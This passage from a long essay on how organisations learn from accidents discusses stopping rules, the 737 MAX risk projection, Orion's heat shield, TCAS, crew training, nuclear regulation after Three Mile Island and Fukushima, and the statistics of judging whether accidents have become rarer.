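Some of this could be sound reasoning. A rover with a 40 per cent chance of failing in each storm would survive three storms only about 22 per cent of the time, so surviving three would be some reason to suspect that the official figure was too high, but hardly enough to justify such a large change in behaviour. In another of their experiments, people rated a manager whose spacecraft had been saved by luck about as highly as one whose mission had gone smoothly, and well above one who had made the same mistakes and been unlucky. An organisation that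 promotes people on such ratings will reward some of them for being lucky.

The participants had nothing at stake in a hypothetical choice about a rover, so the size of the effect may be different in a launch decision. But the direction of the effect closely matches the Shuttle's history.

### Writing stopping rules in advance

If surviving a fault makes people more willing to risk it again, they should decide before operations begin what would make them stop. A stopping rule specifies an event, who must halt operations when it happens, and what they must show before restarting. For example, hot gas damaged a seal on the Shuttle's second flight, so a rule against launching until engineers could explain such damage would have stopped the programme then.

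The event that triggers a stop can also be a set number of failures. Suppose a company promises that its engine will shut down in flight no more than once in 10,000 flights. If the engine is that reliable, the chance of two shutdowns in the first 1,000 flights is only about 1 in 200. The company could therefore agree beforehand to stop flights after the second shutdown, even if both aircraft landed safely.

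New machines constantly depart from their designs, so a programme that stopped for every surprise would never fly. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example if it grounds air ambulances. Strict stopping rules therefore make most sense for faults that no other safeguard would contain.

People can also waive the rules. In 1985 NASA placed a formal constraint on Shuttle launches because of problems with the O-rings, then waived it for every flight up to and including Challenger's last. The same manager imposed the constraint and waived it. If waivers had needed approval from someone outside the programme, the managers would at least have had to explain their reasons.

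### Continuing to fly the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic system called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond to such a movement but did not mention MCAS.

On 3 December FAA staff completed a risk analysis that projected 15.4 further fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths over the life of the fleet if Boeing left the system as it was, according to The Columbian. Boeing was already working on new software, which the FAA expected by July 2019, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same system activated, bringing the total killed to 346. The FAA grounded the type three days later.

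Knowingly accepting 15 crashes would have been indefensible, but that was not quite the choice. The projection covered 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years, and the FAA meant to fix the fault within months. Its head, Steve Dickson, later said that the analysis helped the agency decide how quickly to require a fix, FlightGlobal reports. A rough reconstruction shows why waiting could have seemed reasonable:

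1. 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years is 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 crashes is about one per 9,350 aircraft-years.
2. The fleet had 387 aircraft by March 2019. Over the eight months to July, that many would accumulate 258 aircraft-years.
3. 258 / 9,350 gives about a 3 per cent chance of another crash before the fix.

Even this figure was high by the industry's standards. If each aircraft flew 3,500 hours a year, the rate would be about 30 times the one-in-a-billion limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. Still, a regulator might have accepted a 3 per cent chance over eight months to avoid grounding hundreds of airliners.

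The calculation depended on an assumption about pilots. FAA staff supposed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, and within 10 seconds, according to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If the number of crashes rises in proportion to the share of crews who fail, the result changes enormously:

| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Projected crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash in the eight months |
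|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 24% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 75% |

Some evidence suggested a worse figure than 1 in 100. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before it crashed, and that day's crew landed safely with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. Of the two crews known to have faced the problem, one had died. The directive should have improved the odds for later crews, but nobody had tested by how much. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found no sign that Boeing had shared this with the FAA.

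Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian how he chose such a figure in a different analysis. He asked several FAA pilots how often a crew would mishandle a failure, got wildly different answers and settled on 1 in 100. He said the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a review that Congress ordered after the crashes, called for guidance on uncertain inputs, better data on how crews behave and independent checks of important analyses. At the time, the FAA had one recognised expert in the method.

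Exposure to the uncorrected fault also grew between the two crashes, as Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAX aircraft and increased the fleet by more than half. Pausing deliveries or requiring simulator training on the fault would have cost far less than grounding the type. Neither would have ruled out a second crash, but the FAA had options between grounding every aircraft and carrying on as before.

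Dickson, who took over the FAA after the crashes, told Congress that the agency had not known the root cause in December 2018. The House Transportation Committee replied that the FAA had by then decided that MCAS needed a redesign. The committee could not establish which senior officials had seen the projection, and the FAA's head of aviation safety said he was not familiar with its details. It is therefore unclear whether anyone with the authority to ground the aircraft ever weighed the risk and accepted it.

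### Flying Orion's heat shield again

Orion's heat shield is made of blocks of Avcoat, a material meant to char and wear away evenly, but on Artemis I chunks of it broke off. The capsule returned intact, but the NASA Office of Inspector General warned that such debris could have disabled a parachute, and that a repeat could kill a crew.

NASA traced the problem to trapped gas. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, skipped back out and then made its final descent. Between the two dips the surface heated more slowly, so the outer layer did not become porous enough to let gas escape, but the material underneath was still hot enough to produce it. Pressure built up until the Avcoat cracked. Engineers had missed this in tests before the flight because they used higher heating rates, which seemed harsher but let the gas out.

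Engineers ran 121 tests after the flight and reproduced the cracking. They also found that the few areas of the shield that were porous from the start had not cracked, which helped distinguish the real cause from explanations that were only plausible. Independent reviewers agreed with the explanation.

NASA had installed the next capsule's heat shield before Artemis I flew, so what it learned from that flight came too late to change the hardware for the second. The new shield was worse in one respect, because none of it was porous, compared with about 6 per cent of the old one, a member of the review team told Wattles. In December 2024 NASA decided to keep the new shield and change the re-entry, with a much shallower skip and a steeper descent that would spend less time at peak heating.

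The case for flying was that engineers understood the cause and had removed the conditions that produced it. The Artemis I cabin had stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit, so a crew would have survived even the original fault. The composite structure beneath the Avcoat had briefly withstood re-entry temperatures in tests. Replacing the shield would have meant a long delay and a new manufacturing process with its own uncertainties.

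The objections came from people with relevant experience. Charlie Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield researcher, said that NASA's computer model could predict when cracks would start but not how they would grow. Dan Rasky, who worked on such materials at NASA for more than 30 years, said that a shield losing large chunks is already close to failure. The inspector general had warned that a new path might worsen the loss of shield material or introduce unknown problems. Even Steve Scotti, a NASA researcher who advised the investigation and thought the crew would be safe, called the risk moderate rather than low.

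An essay in The Space Review called the decision normalisation of deviance. The comparison with the Shuttle is partly fair, because NASA knowingly flew a safety-critical part that did not behave as designed. But NASA's engineers had stopped for more than three years, found a cause that outsiders accepted and changed how the capsule flew, whereas the Shuttle's managers kept launching while the damage got worse. The more troubling similarity is that cost and schedule had ruled out the better option, a new shield, before the argument began.

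Artemis II splashed down safely on 10 April 2026. According to NASA (2026), early inspections found that the heat shield had lost much less material, in fewer and smaller pieces, and that its condition matched the ground tests. *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire* reports that the mission's commander saw a little loss around its edge.

The safe landing by itself proved little, and even Camarda had thought it likely. The state of the shield is much better evidence, because engineers had predicted that the new path would reduce the damage, and it did. Camarda mainly feared that success would convince NASA's leaders that their way of making decisions was sound, and the flight could not settle whether it was.

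NASA is making more porous heat shields for later missions, and Universe Today's *Artemis III* reports that the next flight will test an upgraded one. That flight, Artemis III, will not leave Earth orbit. A capsule returning from the Moon travels about 40 per cent faster than one returning from the space station, so it has roughly twice the energy for its weight. Unless NASA adds another test, the new shield will first be used for a return from the Moon on a flight with a crew aboard.

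### When to resume

These cases suggest four conditions for restarting after a serious fault:

1. **Engineers know the cause.** They can reproduce the failure and explain why it did not happen elsewhere. NASA could do this for Orion. De Havilland could not when the Comet returned to service after the Elba crash.
2. **Someone has tested the fix in realistic conditions.** This includes whatever people have to do. The FAA's directive to 737 MAX pilots was a fix that relied on an untested human response.
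3. **Engineers have searched for related faults.** While the 737 MAX was grounded, FAA pilots working in a simulator found a separate flight computer fault that could also push the nose down, and Boeing corrected both.
4. **A named person has accepted the remaining risk.** That person needs the authority to refuse and must have seen the analysis, including the objections to it. Dickson flew the modified 737 MAX before signing the order that returned it to service in November 2020.

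An operator that cannot meet all four may still be able to restart on a smaller scale. For example, NASA had tested Orion's new re-entry path only on the ground and in computer models, and could have flown it first without a crew. An uncrewed flight would have used up a rocket and delayed the programme again, but a mistake would have destroyed the capsule without killing four astronauts.

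## Turning findings into design, procedure and regulation

A repair to one aircraft or capsule protects only the people who travel in it. Protecting anyone else requires turning the finding behind the repair into a design, procedure or rule that others follow. In aviation and nuclear power, this has taken from a few weeks to several decades, often depending on who had to pay for the change and who could force them to make it.

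### Design: keeping airliners apart

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Airlines and governments then began work on a device to warn pilots when air traffic control had failed to keep aircraft apart. The United States did not require all large American airliners to carry one until the end of 1993.

Much of the delay was technical. The FAA's history of the device, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), describes several failed designs. The earliest did not communicate with the other aircraft, so both pilots could dodge in the same direction. Later designs worked in staged encounters, but near busy airports they would have raised so many needless alarms that crews would have stopped trusting them. They also detected only aircraft with the same equipment, so the first airline to buy them would have gained almost no protection.

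In the mid-1970s engineers got round this last problem by using transponders, the radios with which most aircraft already answered air traffic control's radar. TCAS works as follows:

1. It sends a signal to nearby transponders and works out from the replies how far away each aircraft is and how fast it is approaching.
2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to find the time left. Two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 30 seconds.
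3. It first points out the other aircraft so that the pilots can look for it. If a collision is less than about 25 seconds away, it tells them to climb or descend.
4. If both aircraft have the equipment, the two units agree on opposite manoeuvres.

A collision over San Diego in 1978 led the FAA to speed up its work on collision avoidance, and it chose TCAS in 1981. In August 1986 a small aircraft hit an airliner over Cerritos, California, and the following year Congress ordered airlines to fit TCAS by the end of 1991. According to FAA (2012), a set of slides on the system, those two collisions and an earlier one over New York killed 360 people. TCAS might not have prevented the Cerritos collision, because the small aircraft's transponder did not report its altitude. The system could have alerted the airliner's crew to the aircraft but could not have told them whether to climb or descend.

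The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, thought the deadline was too tight. Its report *Safer Skies with TCAS* (1989) warned that airlines would have to take about half their aircraft out of service for at least a few days each. Some airlines planned to ask for exemptions from other safety work, such as inspecting ageing aircraft. No more than two airliners with TCAS had ever flown at the same time, so nobody knew how hundreds of them would affect air traffic control. The office proposed fitting TCAS to 15 to 30 per cent of the fleet first and studying the results for a year. It still wanted a legal deadline, because it expected airlines to delay without one. Congress extended the deadline by two years.

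### Procedure: teaching crews to speak up

On 27 March 1977 a KLM captain began his take-off in fog at Tenerife without clearance, while a Pan Am jumbo jet was still on the runway. His flight engineer asked whether the other aircraft was clear of the runway. The captain said it was, and nobody pressed the point. The collision killed 583 people and remains the deadliest accident in aviation.

Twenty-one months later, a United Airlines DC-8 circled near Portland, Oregon, for about an hour while its crew dealt with a landing gear problem. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 10 of the 189 people aboard, according to the NTSB. The board criticised the captain for not listening to his crew, and the flight engineer for not being assertive enough.

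The NTSB asked the FAA to have its inspectors "urge" airlines to train captains to accept advice and junior crew members to give it. The FAA issued a bulletin in November 1979. According to the letters in the FAA's *Accident Board Recommendations*, the NTSB said it was satisfied the following March, although airlines did not have to provide the training.

In *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation*, Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm trace the training to a 1979 NASA workshop, where researchers showed that most crashes involving human error came from failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. Many of the airlines that attended then planned courses, and United started the first comprehensive American one in 1981. The early courses borrowed heavily from management seminars, and some pilots called them "charm school". In one popular exercise, pilots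 ranked the supplies they would need if they were lost on the Moon. Later courses used situations from real flights and let crews practise together in simulators.

The FAA did not make the training compulsory for all airline pilots until March 1998, more than 19 years after Portland. The delay had one advantage, since a rule in 1980 might have forced every airline to adopt the charm-school version. But until then, pilots whose airlines did not volunteer went without the training.

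### Regulation: after Three Mile Island

The NRC moved much faster after a reactor melted down in March 1979. Within about ten days, it told plants with similar reactors to make sure operators did not override the emergency pumps, essentially the instruction engineers had wanted after the Davis-Besse incident eighteen months before. In May, the NRC ordered the other Babcock & Wilcox plants to stay shut until they had made their first round of changes.

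Larger reforms followed over the next few years. Plants had to install instruments that showed whether a relief valve was actually open and how close the cooling water was to boiling. Each shift gained an adviser with engineering training. Companies reviewed their control rooms for confusing layouts and rewrote their emergency procedures. Under the old procedures, operators had to identify the accident before they could look up what to do. The new ones set out responses to symptoms such as falling pressure, so operators could keep the core covered before they understood the cause. The slowest reform was the introduction of simulators that matched the operators' own plant, which the NRC did not require until 1987.

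The industry also started to police itself. In December 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant with teams that include staff from other companies. It grades the plants, and chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another accident at one plant could have closed the rest.

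Engineers from a rival plant know where to look, and people may admit more to them than to a regulator. But the institute cannot shut down a reactor, and it keeps its inspection reports confidential, so outsiders cannot judge how strict it is. Its inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure probably works best when a regulator can step in if it fails.

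### What makes a change stick

A recommendation addressed to someone with the authority to act still needs a deadline and a record that others can check. The NTSB partly meets both needs. After the 2025 collision near Reagan National Airport, it issued 50 numbered recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. In the letters delivering them, it asked each recipient to reply within 90 days and to refer to every recommendation by number (NTSB, 2026). But the deadline applies only to the reply, and the recipient may refuse to carry out a recommendation.

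After the Portland accident, one NTSB recommendation was that airlines' manuals state the amount of fuel below which a crew should not delay landing. The captain had not known how much he needed for the final approach, and other crews of the same aircraft type gave widely varying estimates. The FAA refused, saying that existing rules on fuel planning were adequate and that few airlines had trouble with fuel. After two exchanges of letters, the NTSB closed the file in April 1982 with the label "unacceptable action", which is on the public record but did not get the figure into the manuals.

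Regulators can order changes, but ordinary rules take them a long time to make. According to the FAA's slides, a new rule normally takes 38 to 42 months, including consultation with the industry and the public. In an emergency the agency can issue an order within days, as it did after the first 737 MAX crash, but these orders usually cover a narrow fault that is cheap to correct.

A law may be needed when a change is expensive and the regulator is unwilling to require it. Since 2020, aircraft in busy American airspace have had to broadcast their positions, but they do not have to carry ADS-B In, the equipment that receives other aircraft's broadcasts and shows them to the pilot. The NTSB has recommended requiring it since 2008, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*. The board found in simulations that ADS-B In could have alerted the airliner's crew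 59 seconds before the 2025 collision (AVweb's *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*). The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to act on this advice as a contributing factor.

Congress did not settle the matter quickly, even after 67 deaths. The Senate unanimously passed a bill in December 2025, but the Pentagon withdrew its support, citing cost and security. The bill then fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed in the House, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. Opponents also worried about the cost to airlines, and the chairman of the House transportation committee called the equipment an "emerging technology", AVweb reported, although air traffic controllers had first used the broadcasts in Alaska in 2001.

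On 17 November 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reports that the pilots' union wants it built into the cockpit, with visual and audible alerts, rather than having crews depend on portable devices. In early December, the committees had still not agreed on rules for military aircraft (AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*). That gap is important because the Army helicopter was not broadcasting its position on the night of the collision.

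In the meantime, the FAA has taken steps to keep helicopters and airliners apart near the airport, and controllers there may no longer rely solely on pilots to see and avoid each other, according to WPXI's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate*. The agency could make these procedural changes without asking airlines to buy anything.

### Strong and weak remedies

Safety engineers commonly rank remedies by how little they depend on people doing the right thing every time. The NTSB's recommendations after the 2025 collision include some of each kind:

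| Remedy | Example from the NTSB's list |
|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | Design helicopter routes that stay vertically clear of the paths to and from runways |
| Add a barrier | Fit newer collision-avoidance units, and study whether they could give escape instructions closer to the ground |
| Warn people | Show nearby traffic in the cockpit, with audible alerts |
| Retrain people | Teach controllers the limits of relying on pilots to see each other |

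If alerts prevent nine out of ten collisions on a badly placed helicopter route, the tenth still happens, and doubling the traffic will make such collisions more frequent. If the FAA moves the route, that particular conflict disappears however busy the airport gets, but the new route may take helicopters over more houses or into other traffic.

Weak remedies are popular because they are cheap and quick, and because the person who receives the recommendation can usually carry them out alone. They also let people avoid admitting that an earlier decision was wrong. On United's DC-8s, new fuel gauges looked much like the old ones but used a different scale. The NTSB asked the FAA to make sure crews knew they could misread the gauges, and the FAA sent a bulletin. Replacing the gauges would have protected pilots who never read the bulletin, but it would have cost more and implied that approving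 them had been a mistake.

It is still sensible to issue a warning while engineers work on something better, but not to treat the warning as the final fix. The NTSB also asked the FAA to make its engineers consider the problem of confusing instruments before approving future changes. This was a stronger remedy, but it did not help aircraft that already had the gauges.

### Fixes that create new problems

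After the hijackings of September 2001, regulators required airliners to have reinforced cockpit doors that pilots could lock from inside. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and flew into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. The designers had concentrated on keeping out an attacker in the cabin, the threat they had just seen. The doors may well have saved more lives than were lost in that crash, but nobody can count any hijackings they prevented.

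The FAA's studies predicted that TCAS, the collision-avoidance system carried on aircraft, would reduce near-collisions by more than 90 per cent but cause a few itself. In July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging over Überlingen, in southern Germany. The Russian crew received a TCAS instruction to climb and a controller's instruction to descend, and they followed the controller. The cargo crew also descended, following their own TCAS, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people.

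A similar collision had nearly happened in Japan seventeen months before, when a pilot also went the opposite way to the instruction from his traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS). Engineers later changed the software so that it could reverse its instructions in more cases where one crew does not comply. The new standard appeared in June 2008, more than seven years after the Japanese near miss. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicts it.

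Introducing a fix in part of a fleet first, as the Office of Technology Assessment had proposed, gives engineers a chance to find problems like these. But it would probably not have revealed this one, which could arise only when two aircraft were on a collision course and a crew obeyed a conflicting order from the ground.

### How organisations forget

Even a good fix can lose its effect over time. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), a guide from a European association of safety specialists, quotes the British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz: "Organizations have no memory. Only people have memory and they move on". According to the guide, organisations can store what they learn in equipment, design rules and procedures. This is another advantage of strong remedies, because a route that stays clear of the runway still works after everyone who remembers the collision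 has retired.

The effects of training fade much more easily. Helmreich and colleagues surveyed pilots several years after their first course in crew cooperation and found that they had become less convinced of its basic ideas, even with refresher training. When asked its purpose, pilots typically said it taught them to work together better. That was true, but they had forgotten that they were meant to work together to catch errors before anyone was killed.

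If nobody records the reasons for a written rule, a new manager who sees an expensive precaution and no accidents may conclude that the precaution is unnecessary. McCormick, Graydon and colleagues argue in *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty* that aviation's formal standards work only because experienced people apply them, many of whom have spent their careers studying accidents. A company in a new industry can copy the standards quickly, but it also has to hire or train people who can apply them.

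Lessons are also less effective outside the organization that developed them. Helmreich and colleagues found that, even within the United States, training courses bought from another airline had less effect than those an airline developed for itself. These courses were even less effective abroad, particularly in countries where contradicting a superior is considered disrespectful. Some airlines therefore rewrote the course to suit their own pilots.

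### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake disconnected the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan from the electricity grid. The emergency generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had prepared it for a wave of less than 6 metres. The water disabled all but one of the generators, along with much of the switchgear and many of the batteries. Three reactors lost their cooling, and their cores melted.

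The plant had many backups, but the same flood could reach most of them. McCormick and colleagues describe a smaller version of this mistake on an airliner, where a galley sink overflowed and ruined all four generator control units beneath it.

Other plants had already shown both halves of the problem:

- **Flooding.** In December 1999 a storm pushed water over the defences of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. The owner then reassessed the flood risk at all its nuclear plants and strengthened their defences.
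- **Loss of power.** In 1988 the NRC required American reactors to be able to survive for a set period without power from either the grid or their main emergency generators. Japan's guidelines said that designers need not consider a long loss of power, because someone would soon restore it.

TEPCO also had its own warning. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the earthquake model behind the figure and asked a professional society to study it further, and in 2011 they were still waiting for the results.

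TEPCO had some reason to doubt the model. Seismologists disagreed about it, and in 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives accused of negligence. A sea wall high enough to stop the wave would have been expensive and slow to build. But TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors or put spare batteries and a generator on higher ground without waiting for seismologists to agree. These measures would have helped against a flood from any cause, and might have been enough to keep the reactors cool.

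A modest precaution helped at Tokai, another Japanese plant down the coast. The operator had recently raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres after the local government revised its tsunami forecast. The wave there reached about 5.4 metres. Workers had not finished sealing the wall, and the plant lost one of its three emergency generators, but the other two kept running.

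A Japanese parliamentary inquiry called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed the close relationship between the regulator and the industry. Both had reasons to avoid new requirements, which would have implied that existing plants were unsafe and given opponents grounds to sue. Japan replaced its regulator in 2012 and brought in stricter standards in July 2013.

### Whether regulation needs deaths

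Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, describes the history of regulating advanced technologies as "a path studded with incidents" and gives cars as one example. Until the 1960s, American road safety policy concentrated on preventing collisions. With about 50,000 people dying on the roads each year, regulators accepted that some collisions would always happen and began requiring manufacturers to protect the people in a car when it crashed.

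Some people go further and claim that regulators act only after deaths. The record is more mixed:

| Lesson | First warning | Change | Delay | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners need a last-resort collision warning | Grand Canyon, 1956 | TCAS on all large US airliners, end of 1993 | 37 years | More fatal collisions |
| Operators should leave the emergency pumps on | Davis-Besse, 1977 | NRC instruction, April 1979 | 18 months | A wrecked reactor, no deaths |
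| Reactors must survive a total loss of power | US risk study, 1975 | NRC rule, 1988 | 13 years | No meltdown from this cause |
| Reactors need better flood defences | Blayais, 1999 | Japanese standards, 2013 | 13 years | Fukushima |
| Pilots need to see nearby traffic on a screen | NTSB advice, 2008 | None by early December 2026 | 18 years so far | 67 deaths near Washington |

The American rule on power loss is the clearest case of foresight, since it came from risk calculations. Three Mile Island probably helped, though, by making the industry expect tougher rules. Safety guidelines for combining genes from different species came before anyone was known to have been harmed. In 1975, after many had paused their experiments, biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the risks. The following year, the US government issued guidelines for the research it funded.

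A near miss can also be enough to change a procedure. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet almost landed on a taxiway at San Francisco, where four other airliners were waiting. The crew had mistaken the taxiway for a runway in the dark, because the parallel runway was closed and unlit. Within weeks the FAA stopped allowing visual approaches there at night when the parallel runway was closed. The change required no new equipment, and the FAA controlled the procedure itself.

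Disasters are also easier to remember than the rules that prevented them. If a regulator acts on a warning and no accident follows, few people hear of it, so any list of famous regulations will overrepresent those that followed accidents. Where accidents are common, almost any new rule will come after one, whether or not the accident prompted it.

Even so, deaths seem to matter most in getting a change made when it would cost a whole industry a lot of money and companies can argue that the danger is unproven. Companies can still argue this after a near miss, because they can credit existing safeguards with preventing an accident. Regulators can weaken the argument by agreeing in advance what evidence would justify a costly rule, such as a set number of close encounters on one route. The NTSB has asked the FAA for a first step towards this, a fixed definition of a close encounter and a public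 database of where they happen.

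## Checking whether accidents have become rarer

A new rule or a redesigned part may not prevent any accidents, even if it is sensible. Checking whether it has worked requires comparing losses per unit of exposure before and after the change, and testing whether chance could explain the difference.

A low death rate in a single year can be largely luck. In 2017, about four billion passengers flew on scheduled commercial flights and seven died in accidents, or about 1 in 570 million. Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, warned against jumping to conclusions from that figure and measured the risk over a decade instead. From 2008 to 2017 it was 1 in 7.9 million, so 2017 looked about 70 times safer than the decade as a whole.

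### How little a few accidents prove

If accidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, any count of them fits a range of true averages:

| Accidents counted | True average, at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

Dividing both ends of the range by the exposure gives an interval for the accident rate. Three accidents in 10 million flights is 0.3 per million, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.88.

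Suppose an airline industry has four fatal accidents one year and two the next, with the same number of flights. Fatal accidents have halved, but this is very little evidence that flying has become safer. If the risk had stayed the same, six accidents would still split at least that unevenly between the two years about 69 per cent of the time. Even a drop from 20 to 10 is weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten.

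Counting deaths makes the problem worse, because one crash can kill hundreds of people, and those deaths are closer to one piece of evidence than to hundreds.

### Airline deaths per boarding

Barnett, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), prefers to count passenger deaths per boarding, which tells travellers their chance of dying on a flight. Deaths per passenger-mile would make an airline look safer for flying longer routes, although much of the danger comes at take-off and landing. Barnett and Jan Reig Torra published the latest figures in 2024, and MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* lists them with the earlier ones:

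| Period | Risk of death per boarding, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk to a passenger boarding an airliner has fallen by about 7 per cent a year, which halves it every decade. It was about 39 times safer to take a flight in the last period than in the first. The trend is too long, and based on too many crashes, to be luck.

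Recent figures for the safest countries are much less reliable. Barnett and Reig Torra sort countries into three groups by their safety records. In each of the two safer groups, the risk in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million. Seven accidents in these two groups killed 153 passengers, 123 of them in one China Eastern crash in 2022. Without that crash, the risk would have been about 1 in 400 million. Since then, crashes in South Korea in December 2024 and India in June 2025, both countries in the second group, have killed more than 400 people. The next update may therefore look like a sharp reversal, which could mislead people as much as 2017 did.

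The third group, all other countries, had 36.5 times as many deaths per boarding as the first. Its risk also roughly halved, although Barnett points out that these countries could in theory catch up faster by applying lessons others have already learned.

The totals also depend on which losses the researchers include. These figures cover accidents and deliberate attacks, but not infections caught on aircraft. Barnett and Reig Torra estimated separately that such infections led to about 4,760 Covid-19 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022.

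### What failed launches taught

A falling accident rate shows that something worked, but not that anyone learned from accidents, so some researchers have looked at whether organisations do better after failures.

In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) studied orbital rocket launches, where success and failure are easy to tell apart and failures are fairly common. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression, a statistical model, to estimate how the odds of a failed launch depended on several factors, including the number of previous successes and failures by the same organisation.

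Organisations with more past failures were less likely to fail again, while past successes made little difference. The model also discounted older experience. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, after a year organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures, but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, about 70 per cent of a lesson from a failure would remain after three years, compared with 4 per cent of a lesson from a success.

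Madsen and Desai's explanation is that failure makes people look for causes and write down what they find. In University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai gives the Space Shuttle as an example. NASA did little after foam hit a booster in October 2002, because the mission succeeded, but the loss of Columbia led to a major investigation and 29 recommended changes.

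In *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*, Liu and Triantis interpret this study and similar ones of airlines and mines as showing that organisations learn more from worse failures. If so, they learn least from near misses, where they could learn without suffering a loss.

### A die that seems to learn

In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) argue that the usual statistical test can find learning where there is none. The test, which Madsen and Desai used, relates the chance of failure on each attempt to the running totals of past successes and failures.

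A die shows what can go wrong. Roll it twelve times and call a six a failure. Suppose that sixes come up on the fourth and ninth rolls, and sort the rolls by the number of failures so far:

| Past failures | Past successes before each roll | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | Three successes, then a failure |
| 1 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Four successes, then a failure |
| 2 | 7, 8, 9 | Three successes |

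A failure adds one to the total of past failures, so the next roll belongs in the next row. Each failure is therefore the last roll in its row, where the number of past successes is highest. This makes it look as if successes lead to failure and each failure makes the die safer again.

Fitting a simple straight-line version of the test to these twelve rolls gives absurd results. Each past success appears to raise the chance of failure by 21 percentage points, and each past failure appears to cut it by 80. Both results are statistically significant by the conventional standard, even though past rolls of a die don't affect later ones.

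Bennett and Snyder ran the same kind of test on 1,000 sets of random data. Each set had 1,000 attempts, and every attempt had the same 1 per cent chance of failure. They should have found a significant effect in about 5 per cent of the sets, but they found one in about half. In the example they print, one past failure seemed to reduce the risk by three percentage points, which is three times the actual risk.

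A second problem with running totals is that a lucky or unlucky streak early on affects every later value. The standard tables for judging significance apply only when such effects fade, so using them on running totals makes coincidences look significant far too often.

Bennett and Snyder then tried the test on American liver transplants. It indicated that hospitals learned strongly from patients who died within a day of surgery, but the apparent learning was about twice as strong when the researchers assigned the deaths at random.

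They suggest counting only the failures among the last few attempts. On simulated data, this method measured learning correctly, including when there was none. On the real transplants, it found no sign of learning. After a patient died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying that soon was about 2 per cent, compared with the usual 1.2 per cent.

The transplant result is weak evidence about rockets. Two patients treated one after the other may share a tired team or a difficult week, which would hide any learning. Some transplant patients are also so ill that doctors can learn little from their deaths. A launch failure usually leads to a long investigation, and the next rocket flies after the repair, so Bennett and Snyder's method would suit launches better than surgery.

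Bennett and Snyder did not rerun the launch data, and they do not claim that organisations never learn from failure. Madsen and Desai's model lets old experience fade, which may have reduced both problems. But Madsen and Desai's main finding, that organisations learn from failures but not from successes, matches the pattern that the flaw produces in random data. The figures of 89 and 34 per cent come from the same model, so they are doubtful too. Better evidence comes from cases in which engineers found and removed a specific cause of failure. The Delta rocket's designers, for example, replaced the parts that had failed on Thor. Such cases show that organisations can learn from failure, but not how often they do.

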